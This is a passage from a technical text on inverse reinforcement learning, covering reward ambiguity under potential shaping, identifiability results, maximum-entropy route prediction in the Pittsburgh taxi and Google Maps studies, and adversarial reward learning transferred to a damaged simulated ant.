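2. Give each best action the reward that makes its total come out at exactly that value, which is Ψ(s) minus the discounted average of Ψ over the next states.
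3. Give every other action any reward that makes its total lower than Ψ(s).

Suppose an agent in the two-step example always chooses B. The observer might assign a value of 5 to the first state and 3 to the second. The reward in the second state is then 3, and the reward for B is 5 − 0.9 × 3 = 2.3. The reward for A can be 4.9, zero or minus a million. A perfect agent never takes A, so its behaviour doesn't show how bad A is.

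Zero reward everywhere satisfies Ng and Russell's inequalities but is not in this set, because Skalse and colleagues treat ties differently. They assume that the agent takes every best action at least some of the time, so an action it never takes must be strictly worse. Ng and Russell allow the agent to always choose the same one of several equally good actions.

If the observer has only recordings of an optimal agent, not its whole policy, even more rewards fit. The agent may never enter large parts of its world, and the rewards there can be almost anything, as long as they don't make going there worthwhile.

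### Why potential shaping leaves choices unchanged

A softmax agent reveals more, because it takes every action sometimes and takes bad ones less often than mediocre ones. If the observer knows the noise scale σ, the size of the rewards is no longer arbitrary: multiplying them by 10 would make the agent's choices much less noisy. Potential shaping, however, still changes the rewards without changing the choices. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, with a potential of 0 once the task has ended. The shaped reward is

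r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

When the agent enters a state, it receives γ times the state's potential, and when it leaves one step later, it loses the full potential. The later loss is discounted by an extra factor of γ, so the two amounts cancel. Over a whole path, only the loss for leaving the starting state s remains, so the total discounted reward of every path from s falls by the same amount, Φ(s), whichever action the agent takes first.

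Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. The proof for softmax choice uses the two equations that define its values:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = σ ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ), with the sum running over the actions.

Suppose the state values under the shaped reward are V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). Putting this and r′ into the first equation gives

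Q′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) [V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

The terms with Φ(s′) cancel. Putting Q′ into the second equation gives V(s) − Φ(s) again, so the assumed values satisfy both equations, and they are correct because the equations have only one solution. The values of all actions in state s have changed by the same amount, so the differences between them, and therefore the choice probabilities, are the same as before.

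Adding a constant to every reward in a task that never ends is a special case of potential-based shaping. With γ = 0.9, giving every state a potential of −10 adds exactly 1 to every reward. In a task that ends, the potential has to return to zero at the end, which is why the constant changed the agent's choices in the two-step example.

### Why nothing else does

If rewards can depend on both the state and the action, potential shaping is the only remaining source of ambiguity for a softmax agent with a known noise scale, discount factor and environment. The second equation above makes the probability of an action exp([Q(s,a) − V(s)]/σ). Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives

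σ ln π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s).

Now suppose a different reward r′, with state values V′, leads to the same policy. It satisfies the same equation with the same left-hand side. Subtracting one equation from the other and writing Φ(s) for V(s) − V′(s) gives

r′(s,a) − r(s,a) = γ Σ p(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

which is potential shaping.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a closely related result. For any softmax policy and any choice of state values v, exactly one reward function produces both:

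r(s,a) = σ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′).

The policy gives no information about v, so the observer is missing one number for each state. A normalising action supplies these numbers.

If the observer sets v to zero everywhere, the formula reduces to r(s,a) = σ ln π(a|s), so the logarithm of the policy, scaled by σ, is a reward function that explains the behaviour perfectly. An agent with this reward has no reason to look ahead, since every state has the same value of zero, and it takes each action with exactly the observed probability. Any softmax agent, however farsighted, therefore behaves the same as an agent that considers only these immediate rewards.

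This also explains why frequency ratios can fit the observed choices well and still give the wrong reward. With a uniform baseline, the log of the frequency ratio is the log policy plus a constant that depends only on the number of actions available in the state. If every state has the same number of actions and the task never ends, using this log ratio as the reward reproduces the observed choices exactly. It equals the true reward, up to a constant, only if the true discounted future value is the same for every action the agent could take.

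### A twin of the two-step example

If the middle state of the two-step example (the one B leads to) has a potential of 1 and the first state has a potential of 0, the reward for A stays at 1. The reward for B rises from 0 to 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the reward in the middle state falls from 2 to 2 − 1 = 1. The value of B is still 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8.

The other rewards that earlier explained this example are also shaped versions of the true one.

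| Reward function | Potential of first state | Potential of middle state | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward in middle state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Twin | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| A and middle state set to zero | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Log policy | 2.17 | 2 | −1.17 | −0.37 | 0 |

In every row, B is worth 0.8 more than A and the agent chooses it 69 per cent of the time, but the reason differs between rows. Under the true rewards, B gives no reward itself and is worth choosing only because it leads to the middle state. Under the twin, B is almost as rewarding as A, and the middle state adds only a modest bonus.

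The Bayesian observer can't tell the twins apart either. Skalse and colleagues prove that Ramachandran and Amir's version of softmax choice has the same ambiguity as the version used here. If the prior makes the twin twice as likely as the true rewards, the twin stays twice as likely however many choices the observer sees. Ng and Russell assume that rewards depend only on the state, as do Ramachandran and Amir. This assumption about the agent excludes many twins, but it is false in the two-step example, because A and B start from the same state and have different rewards.

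### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues argue that an observer often doesn't need to find the one true reward. It is enough that all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result when the observer uses them. They treat a source of data as a function f that turns a reward function into observations, such as the policy of a softmax agent. The intended use is another function, g, that turns a reward function into an answer, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient for that use if, for any two reward functions R₁ and R₂,

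f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Any of the twin rewards can be used to find the best policy in the same environment, because they all make B the best action. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they study are good enough for this purpose. But the agent's choices are not enough to learn how rewarding B is in itself, since its reward could be 0, 0.9 or anything else.

Data from an exactly optimal agent are enough to find the best policy but not to predict how a softmax agent with the same rewards would behave. The softmax agent's mistakes depend on how much worse the other actions are, which the optimal agent's choices don't reveal. Data from a softmax agent are also enough to find the best policy if the agent treats later choices as optimal, as in Ramachandran and Amir's model, because its most frequent action in each state is then the best one.

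If every reward that fits the data gives the same answer, the data determine that answer, and the observer could in principle compute it without inferring a reward. In the two-step example, an observer who wants the best action can note that a softmax agent chooses B more often. Inferring a reward may still be the easiest way to compute the answer, or the only practical way when data are limited. But the ambiguity matters when the observer wants to use the reward to learn something that the behaviour doesn't already determine.

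### Asking about parts of a path

Other kinds of data can remove ambiguity that choices leave. For example, a person with the true rewards could compare pairs of paths, with a higher chance of preferring the one with the higher total, again by a softmax rule with a noise scale of 1. Comparing the complete paths doesn't help, because the true rewards and the twin give the same totals, 1 for A and 1.8 for B followed by the middle state. But the observer can ask the person to compare A with B alone, ignoring where B leads. Under the true rewards, the person prefers A 73 per cent of the time, while under the twin the figure would be only 52 per cent.

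Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind, between fragments of any length, determine the reward of every transition that can occur. Comparisons between complete paths from the start leave some potential shaping undetected. The result for fragments assumes that people can judge a step without thinking about what it leads to, which may be hard if the step matters mainly because of what follows.

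It also depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form. Skalse and colleagues show that a person who makes random errors reveals more than one who never errs, because an observer can infer from the frequency of the errors how close two options are in value. Comparisons without errors reveal only the order of the options. If someone always prefers a prize of 2 to a prize of 1, and a prize of 1 to nothing, the observer can't tell whether they would swap a certain prize of 1 for a 60 per cent chance of 2. So when the results of actions are uncertain, error-free comparisons of paths may not be enough to find the best policy.

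### Using the reward somewhere else

The most demanding use is transfer to a different environment. When B leads to the middle state only half the time, the agent chooses it 48 per cent of the time, as before. Under the twin reward, B is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.35, so the predicted rate is 59 per cent. The prediction differs because the twin's reward for B includes the potential of the middle state even when the agent does not reach it.

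The observer could avoid this particular error by attaching the extra 0.9 to arriving in the middle state instead of to B. Both sets of rewards would then make B worth 0.9 in the new environment. Ng, Harada and Russell defined shaping this way, which is why their result holds in every environment.

Letting rewards depend on the next state creates another ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to a room on the left or a room on the right with equal probability. One reward function might give the agent nothing in either room, while another gives it 5 on the left and −5 on the right. Both average zero, so the agent's choices are the same. If someone locks the door on the right, so that the action always leads left, the action's immediate reward is 0 under the first reward function and 5 under the second.

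Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Wherever the transition probabilities differ between the two environments, for any set of average rewards, some reward function fits the original behaviour perfectly and gives the actions those averages in the new environment. Even a slight change in the probabilities is enough, although the rewards then have to be very large, which an observer with a sensible prior would consider unlikely. They suggest collecting data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity.

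All these results assume unlimited data and an agent that chooses exactly as the observer believes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also examines what happens when the second assumption is wrong. The true reward may then not be among those that fit.

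## Drivers choosing routes: matching features at scale

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm imitates an agent by matching its discounted feature totals, since policies with the same totals earn the same reward under any weights. If the distance between the totals is at most ε, the rewards also differ by at most ε, provided the absolute values of the weights add up to no more than 1.

The program works as follows:

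1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the agent beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is no more than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for these weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

When the procedure stops, no choice of weights makes the agent score much better than every policy on the list. Some mixture of those policies then nearly matches the agent's totals. To follow this mixture, the program picks one policy at random before each trip and uses it for the whole trip.

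The weights in step 2 only have to distinguish the agent's behavior from the program's attempts so far. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post about a similar proposal, therefore describes them as a classifier. Adversarial methods later trained neural networks to make the same distinction.

Abbeel and Ng tested the procedure in a driving simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The program imitated every style, and most of the weights made sense. Hitting a car had a weight of −0.08 for a careful driver and 0.23 for one who hit as many cars as possible. But in one style, the driver kept to the right-hand verge and left it only to hit cars in the right lane. He spent 71 per cent of the time on the verge, yet the verge received a slightly lower weight than the right lane (0.056 and 0.059). Other features, such as the distance to the nearest car, presumably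 explain why the program still kept to the verge.

### The least committed distribution

Matching features doesn't single out a policy either. Suppose a driver can take routes of one, two or three miles, and averages two. She might always take the two-mile route, split her trips evenly between the other two, or use all three equally often. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) chooses the matching distribution with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is largest when all routes are equally likely. This distribution shows no preference beyond what the features require. In the example, it gives each route a third of the trips.

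Write P(ζ) for the probability of route ζ, f(ζ) for its feature totals and f̃ for the average totals in the observed trips. The problem is to

maximise −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier to each constraint, here w for the features and λ for the total probability. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives

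−ln P(ζ) − 1 + w·f(ζ) + λ = 0, and therefore P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is softmax choice among whole routes, with a noise scale of 1 and the multipliers as reward weights. The weights that satisfy the constraints also make the observed routes as likely as possible.

The method also has a baseline, in which all the weights are zero and every route is equally likely, so how the observer counts routes affects the prediction. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them begin with the same road. Their method gives each route a third of the traffic. Ramachandran and Amir's version of softmax splits the traffic equally at the first junction, so the two routes that share a road get 25 per cent each and the other gets 50 per cent.

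Ziebart and colleagues see this as a flaw, because equally good routes should be equally likely. But if the two routes differ only in which side of a car park they pass, drivers probably think of them as one route, and an even split at the junction is more realistic. The same problem arose for softmax with cocoa as a substitute for coffee.

### One update on two roads

Suppose drivers can reach a station by 3 miles of highway or 2 miles of side street. The features are highway miles and street miles. Of 100 drivers, 80 take the highway, so the average driver covers 2.4 highway miles and 0.4 street miles. With both weights at zero, the model predicts that half the drivers take each road, for averages of 1.5 highway miles and 1.0 street miles.

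The gradient, which is the direction in which the likelihood rises fastest, is the observed features minus the expected ones:

highway: 2.4 − 1.5 = 0.9

street: 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6.

With a step size of 0.2, the weights become 0.18 and −0.12. The highway's reward is now 3 × 0.18 = 0.54 and the street's is 2 × (−0.12) = −0.24, so the predicted share for the highway rises to 69 per cent. Further updates bring it to 80 per cent, where the expected features match the observed ones and the gradient is zero. The final weights are 0.32 and −0.21.

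According to these weights, drivers enjoy every mile on the highway. Weights of −0.10 and −0.84 also predict that 80 per cent of drivers take the highway route, but they imply that drivers dislike both kinds of driving. The choices provide only one equation, 3w₁ − 2w₂ = ln 4, for two unknown weights, so the solution the program finds depends on where it starts. If a diversion lengthened the highway route to 6 miles, the first pair of weights would predict that 91 per cent of drivers take it, and the second pair 75 per cent. Trips between other places, with other combinations of highway and street, could show which pair is right.

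### The same update on a road network

A city has far too many routes to list. Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected features for a trip without listing them:

1. Backward pass: set Z to 1 at the destination and 0 everywhere else. For every other road segment, repeatedly replace Z with exp(reward of the segment) times the sum of Z over the segments it leads to. Z approaches the sum of exp(reward) over all routes from that segment to the destination.
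2. Turn probabilities: at each junction, give every turn a probability proportional to the Z of the segment it leads to.
3. Forward pass: start with a probability of 1 at the origin and spread it through the network turn by turn. Add up the expected number of visits to each segment.
4. Gradient: multiply the visits by the features of each segment to get the expected features, and subtract these from the observed ones. Adjust the weights and go back to step 1.

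The logarithm of Z is the state value under softmax choice without discounting, so on a road network this model is the same as the economists'.

Z can grow without limit if the penalty for driving is too small, even when every reward is negative. Each extra segment makes a route less likely, but there are more long routes than short ones, including routes that go round in circles. If every segment offers two ways to carry on without arriving and has a reward of −0.5, each extra segment multiplies the routes' combined contribution to Z by 2 × exp(−0.5), or about 1.2. If the reward is −1, the factor is about 0.74 and the sum converges.

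### When chance affects the route

The formula for P(ζ) assumes that the driver's choices fully determine her route. For problems where chance also affects the outcome, Ziebart and colleagues proposed an approximation in 2008 that multiplies the formula by the probabilities of the random events along the way.

Suppose a bridge always brings a reward of −1. A tunnel brings 0 on half of all days and −4 on the other half, when it is jammed, and the driver can't tell in advance which it will be. The tunnel's average reward is −2, so the bridge is better. But the approximation scores each road by the average of exp(reward), which is 0.51 for the tunnel and 0.37 for the bridge, so it predicts that she takes the tunnel 58 per cent of the time. The good days account for almost all of the tunnel's score, as if she could partly choose whether the tunnel is jammed.

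*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) corrected this. Causal entropy counts only the uncertainty in the agent's choices, given what it knows when it makes each one. The earlier entropy also counted randomness in the environment, which could produce policies that seek out unpredictable places, as Osa and colleagues explain. Maximising causal entropy leads to softmax choice on Q, as in Rust's model of the bus manager. Q averages over the possible outcomes before we take the exponential, so the tunnel scores exp(−2), or 0.14, and the prediction falls to 27 per cent.

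The error can also make a driver's choices impossible to explain. Suppose the only feature is delay, which is 1 on the bridge and either 0 or 4 in the tunnel. No weight on delay brings the 2008 prediction for the tunnel below 47 per cent, so the approximation can't account for a driver who takes the tunnel 27 per cent of the time.

Researchers have since built on causal entropy. Osa and colleagues describe a 2016 method by Shiarlis and colleagues that also learns from failed demonstrations, by favouring policies whose features differ from those of the failures. According to Rawat and Rust, Haarnoja and colleagues (2017) added the entropy bonus to ordinary reinforcement learning, where it keeps a program trying every action while it learns.

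### Taxis in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 25 Yellow Cab drivers, whose GPS devices recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving in and around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. They divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403 trips. The road network had over 300,000 segments. The 22 features of a route were the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed level and on each number of lanes, plus the number of turns of each kind. To save computation, they considered only reasonably good routes.

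Each model received the start and end of a test trip and predicted the route.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Softmax on actions, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Softmax on actions, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
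| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum margin planning looks for costs that give the driver's route a lower total cost than any alternative by a clear margin, and it works badly when no such costs exist. Maximum entropy did significantly better than every other method on each measure. It gave the drivers' routes a typical probability about 2.9 times as high as softmax on actions, which is Ramachandran and Amir's choice rule. But predicting the fastest route from road speeds alone matched 72 per cent of the distance, and all the other preferences in the model added 6 percentage points.

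Ziebart and colleagues reported the weights as costs in seconds, normalised so that interstate driving counts as the time it takes at 65 miles per hour. On this scale, each road segment adds an extra 1.4 seconds, which penalises routes made up of many short roads. The weights describe the collective preferences of 25 drivers, whose individual preferences may have differed. A taxi's route may also reflect the fare or the passenger's instructions, which the features do not include.

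The drivers' preferences don't depend on where they are going, so an observer can also use the weights to guess a destination. A taxi heading west is probably not going to the east side, because its route so far would be very inefficient for that trip. Bayes' theorem turns this kind of evidence into a probability for each possible destination. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used the same approach to predict the next turn as well.

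The model also assumes that drivers are equally noisy everywhere. Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022), in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that taxi drivers looking for customers may choose more carefully in some parts of a city than in others. Their method infers a noise scale for each state along with the rewards. This is more realistic, but the ambiguity between noise and reward size then arises separately in every state, so the observer has to assume that states with similar features have similar noise.

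### The world's roads

Ziebart and colleagues suggested adding features for particular regions or even roads. Barnes and colleagues, in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), did this for the whole world. As of August 2026, Rawat and Rust knew of no larger published application of inverse reinforcement learning. The network has about 200 million states. The data cover two weeks and include 110 million training trips and 10 million test trips, with the two sets taken from different dates. The average car trip is 9.7 kilometres long and crosses about 100 road segments.

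The reward has two parts. One is a neural network that scores a road by features such as predicted travel time, distance, surface and speed limit. The other is a separate parameter for every link from one road segment to the next, which brings the total to about 360 million parameters. A penalty on the size of these link parameters pushes them towards zero unless the trip data supports a different value.

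Google had a practical reason to infer rewards instead of copying drivers' turns. The best turn at a junction depends on the destination, so a policy would have to cover every combination of junction and destination. The reward for a road link is the same for every destination, so Google can compute it once, store it and answer each request with a fast search for the best route.

Training takes a lot of computation because each change in the weights requires new backward and forward passes for each trip. Barnes and colleagues made it practical in several ways. They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. They also made training 16 per cent faster by starting the backward pass from the reward of the best route to the destination, which an ordinary route finder can compute quickly. Merging links that offer no choice, and splitting junctions with unusually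 many exits, made training 2.7 times as fast.

Their main innovation was to change the assumption about how drivers plan. In their model, a driver weighs up all the possibilities for the next few links and assumes that she will take the best route from there. Extending this horizon indefinitely gives maximum entropy, and cutting it to one link gives Ramachandran and Amir's rule. With a horizon of ten links, the model made the most accurate predictions and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy. A limited horizon also stops Z from growing without limit, which had disrupted training when rewards came close to zero. The final model still took 1.4 years of graphics-processor time to train, spread over many processors.

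Barnes and colleagues report a 16 to 24 per cent improvement in route quality, measured by the share of test trips where the program's best route exactly matches the driver's. The baseline is the fastest route after hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For cars worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, a relative increase of 16 per cent. For mopeds and scooters, they rose from 44.8 to 55.6 per cent, a relative increase of 24 per cent, but only in nine metropolitan areas, because worldwide data were not available. The average overlap between predicted and actual car routes rose less, from 69 to 72 per cent. These figures don't measure whether drivers arrived sooner or were happier with their routes.

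### A weight for every link

The largest link parameters mostly reflect the map data. Barnes and colleagues checked the places with the largest values in several regions and found errors. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes, so routes took a long, narrow detour. The program corrected this by giving the gated link a large positive reward. In Spokane, the map wrongly showed a stretch with flexible posts as open to cars, and the program gave it a large negative reward.

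Drivers in Spokane avoid that stretch of road because they can't drive through it, not necessarily because they dislike it. As with the worms' passive movement, the learned reward reflects the observer's mistake about the environment. The correction is useful for choosing routes, but if the city removed the posts, the program would keep avoiding the road until it had learned from new trips.

Even with a perfect map, the observer could not determine the link parameters from any number of trips. If the observer lowers the reward for every link into Mill Street by 1 and raises the reward for every link out of it by 1, the predictions stay the same, because this is potential shaping without discounting.

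Google's program reaches one of these solutions because it penalises large link parameters, forbids positive total rewards and starts from the hand-tuned costs. These are the programmers' decisions rather than facts about drivers. In the taxi study, all roads with the same features have the same reward. This prevents the rewards of the links around one street from being changed separately, but it also means the model can't represent a dislike of one particular road.

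Each region's model also predicted less well outside that region. Barnes and colleagues attribute this to local preferences. It could also come from differences in how the map describes roads, or from local conditions missing from the features.

### Does predicting routes confirm the weights?

Accurate predictions for new trips are some evidence that the weights reflect drivers' preferences. Many of these trips have origins and destinations that the program has not seen together, so a program that had only memorised complete routes would fail on them. But the test trips use the same roads in the same two weeks as the training trips. The drivers were also using Google Maps for navigation, so some may have been following its directions instead of their own preferences.

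Different assumptions about how drivers plan can give almost the same accuracy. In the nine metropolitan areas, the best version of maximum entropy matched 50.1 per cent of car trips exactly, compared with 49.9 per cent for Ramachandran and Amir's rule and 50.3 per cent for the ten-link horizon. Even with 360,000 test trips, the difference between maximum entropy and the ten-link horizon had a p-value of 0.051. Changing the reward model made a much larger difference. With the ten-link horizon, a simple weighted sum of features matched 45.5 per cent. Accuracy is therefore weak evidence for any one account of drivers' planning, even though the inferred weights depend on which account is used.

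Two common measures of accuracy can rank the same rewards differently. With the ten-link horizon, a model with link parameters but no neural network matched 49.3 per cent of car trips exactly, compared with 46.3 per cent for the neural network alone. But the link-parameter model's average negative log-likelihood, which is lower for better predictions, was 26.7, compared with 3.6 for the neural network. An exact match depends only on which route ranks first, which is enough for a program that recommends routes. The likelihood also depends on how far behind the other routes are, which an observer needs to know to infer how much drivers care about each feature.

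Adding a road into Mill Street would be a better test. The new road would have no link parameter yet, so the observer would have to estimate its reward from its features. Under the altered weights, drivers who use it would avoid the false penalty for entering Mill Street but still receive the false bonus for leaving. If the new route is really as good as the only existing one, half the drivers should take it, but the altered weights predict that 73 per cent will. Closing a road would not distinguish the original weights from the altered ones around Mill Street, because both give the remaining routes the same relative rewards.

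## A simulated ant that loses two legs: rewards in a new environment

The test trips in Google's study used the same roads as the training trips. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave inferred rewards a harder test by changing the agent's body. They trained a simulated four-legged robot, known as the ant, to run forwards using a reward they had written, then hid that reward and inferred another from recordings of the ant running. They then shrank and disabled its two front legs, so that its old gait no longer worked, and trained a new gait using only the inferred reward.

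The damaged ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, whereas the healthy ant had run sideways. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Method | What it carried over | Score with two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | True reward | 315.5 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, reward depends on state only | Inferred reward | 130.3 |
| Earlier adversarial method, reward depends on state only | Inferred reward | −43.4 |
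| Earlier adversarial method, reward depends on state and action | Inferred reward | −44.8 |
| Generative adversarial imitation learning | Policy | −58.8 |

Training on the inferred reward reached about 41 per cent of the score reached by training on the true reward. With the methods that scored below zero, the ant failed to move forwards. At the time, Fu and colleagues knew of only one other inverse reinforcement learning method that could handle such complex bodies without a model of their physics.

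The comparison with imitation learning is uneven, because the imitator used its old policy in the new body without retraining. The earlier adversarial method did retrain, but it was already poor at imitation. In separate tests on a healthy ant, it scored 461, compared with 1,359 for the imitator and 1,538 for the expert. Its failure with the damaged ant is therefore weak evidence about transfer.

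### Fooling a classifier

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) argues that a program doesn't need to infer a reward if its only goal is to act like the expert. The paper describes behaviour by its occupancy measure, which is how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Only one policy produces any given occupancy measure, so a program that matches the expert's occupancy measure also matches the expert's policy. The paper proves that if a program infers a reward by maximum causal entropy, with no restriction on the reward's form, and then trains on it, the resulting policy has the same occupancy measure as the expert. The program can therefore get the same result by matching the occupancy measure directly.

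Matching the recordings exactly would be a mistake, because most combinations of state and action never appear in them, and the program would learn to avoid all of these. Generative adversarial imitation learning uses a classifier instead, in a procedure that *Imitation Learning* (2021) sets out:

1. Let the current policy act, and record what it does.
2. Train a neural network, the discriminator, to tell the program's actions from the expert's.
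3. Adjust the policy to make its actions harder to tell apart from the expert's, and go back to step 1.

The discriminator estimates log frequency ratios, like the logistic regression in the habitat studies, but its baseline is the program's own behaviour. In the two-step example, the expert chooses B 69 per cent of the time. If the program starts by choosing at random, the log ratios are 0.32 for B and −0.48 for A, so the program shifts towards B. Once it also chooses B 69 per cent of the time, both log ratios are zero. Fu and colleagues point out that a perfectly trained discriminator ends up giving every action a 50 per cent chance of being the expert's, which makes it useless as a reward for training a new policy.

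### When equivalent rewards part company

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning keeps the alternating procedure but gives the discriminator a fixed form:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / [exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)].

Here π is the program's current policy, which is already known, so the network only has to learn f. The policy's reward in each round is the discriminator's log odds, f(s,a) − ln π(a|s). These rewards add up to the total of f plus a bonus for randomising, which is what a softmax agent with a noise scale of 1 maximises. When the program matches the expert, D is one half everywhere, and f(s,a) equals the logarithm of the expert's policy.

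The log policy, used as a reward, explains the expert's behaviour perfectly, but it contains potential shaping. Fu and colleagues tried it in a random environment with 16 states and four actions. After they changed the transition probabilities, a policy trained on this reward did only marginally better than choosing actions at random.

The two-step example shows why. When B reaches the rewarded state only half the time, it is worth 0.9 under the true rewards, less than A's 1. But the shaped twin gives B itself a reward of 0.9, which makes it worth 1.35, so a program that maximises the twin's rewards takes B and loses 0.1. More generally, if q is the chance that B reaches the rewarded state, B is worth 1.8q under the true rewards and 0.9 + 0.9q under the twin. B is the better action only when q is above 56 per cent, but the program takes it whenever q is above 11 per cent. At 12 per cent,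 the program gives up a reward of 1 for an action worth 0.22.

Fu and colleagues give an example in which an agent keeps losing reward indefinitely. From state S, the agent can go to A, which gives a reward of 1, or to B, which gives −1, and then it returns to S. A shaped reward gives 1 for the action that leads to A and −1 for the action that leads to B. If someone swaps where the two actions lead, an agent with the shaped reward keeps choosing the same action and loses 1 on every round. A reward for particular leg movements would fail in the same way once those movements no longer carried the ant forwards.

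### Separating the reward from the shaping

To remove the shaping, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

f(s,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g is the reward and depends only on the current state. The function h is a potential that can absorb the shaping. The algorithm learns both together but transfers only g to the new environment.

Suppose the true reward r also depends only on the state, and the transitions are deterministic. The log policy of a softmax agent is then Q − V, which gives

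g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

If the states are connected in the right way, g must equal the true reward plus a constant, and h must equal the state value plus a constant. In the random environment, this version recovered the true reward. In a maze where the researchers moved the wall between training and testing, it was the only method that consistently reached the goal. The other methods steered the agent along the old path, which was now blocked.

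A reward that explains behaviour only near the final policy is hard to use for training a new policy from scratch, because it may no longer penalise the mistakes of earlier attempts. Fu and colleagues therefore trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

### The conditions of the guarantee

The proof requires deterministic transitions because the log policy depends on the action, while h(s′) depends on the state that the action leads to. If the same action can lead to different states, f can match the log policy only on average. The proof also assumes that training finds the best possible discriminator.

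The requirement that the true reward depend only on the state fails in the two-step example, because A and B bring different rewards from the same state. An observer who imposes it must attribute B's whole advantage of 0.8 to the later state, and so infers a unique but wrong reward of 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 for that state instead of 2. Under the inferred reward, B is better than A however rarely B reaches the later state.

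Restricting the reward can also make imitation worse. On the half-cheetah, another simulated runner, it cut the score from 1,840 to 892 in an unchanged environment, perhaps because the half-cheetah's true reward depends partly on its actions.

The states must also be linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. In the example with S, A and B, the agent can reach A and B only from S, and S only from A and B, so A and B are linked to each other but not to S. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward at S and subtracting 10 at A and B leaves every choice unchanged, because the changes cancel over each round trip from S (9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0). The rewards at S, A and B are now 9, −9 and −11 instead of 0, 1 and −1. If the agent later gains the option of staying at S, it will stay there forever under the altered rewards,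 collecting a true reward of 0. If it could have stayed put in every state from the start, all three states would have been linked, and we could have ruled out the altered rewards from its choices.

Cao and colleagues object that this condition doesn't specify the role of the agent's actions. If chance can lead from any state to any other, all the states are linked, but an agent with only one available action still reveals nothing about its reward. They instead define links through different actions. They prove that if transitions are deterministic, or if the actions are varied enough, linked states are necessary and sufficient to identify a reward that depends only on the state.

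### A second environment

If rewards can depend on actions, one environment is not enough, but Cao and colleagues prove that two can be. In the two-step example, the original choices give the equation

r(B) + 0.9 × r(second state) − r(A) = 0.8.

When B reaches the second state half the time, the agent chooses B 48 per cent of the time, which gives another equation:

r(B) + 0.45 × r(second state) − r(A) = −0.1.

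Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.45 × r(second state) = 0.9. The second state's reward is therefore 2, and B's immediate reward is 1 lower than A's, which rules out the twin.

Comparing agents with different discount factors can also identify the payoff in the second state, r. An agent with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5 values both actions at 1 and chooses each half the time. The payoff must then satisfy (0.9 − 0.5) × r = 0.8 − 0, so r is again 2. The observer must know both discount factors and that the agents have the same rewards and noise scale.

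A deadline can also provide the missing information. If the agent has only one move left, it chooses B 27 per cent of the time, because it will never reach the second state. The log odds are then −1, which is the difference in immediate reward. Cao and colleagues extend a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues on problems with deadlines, showing that an observer can identify the reward up to a constant by watching behaviour change as the deadline approaches. This holds when the rewards stay the same over time and the observer knows what the final state is worth. The agent must also be able to reach every state, and its possible sequences of actions must be varied enough.

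Small differences between environments are less useful in practice because the observer has to estimate choice probabilities from limited data. If B reached the second state 95 per cent of the time in the new environment, the two equations would differ by only 0.045 × r. An error of 0.05 in the log odds, or about one percentage point in the probability of B, would then shift the estimated payoff by 1.1. When B reaches the second state half the time, the same error shifts the estimate by 0.11.

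### A test before collecting data

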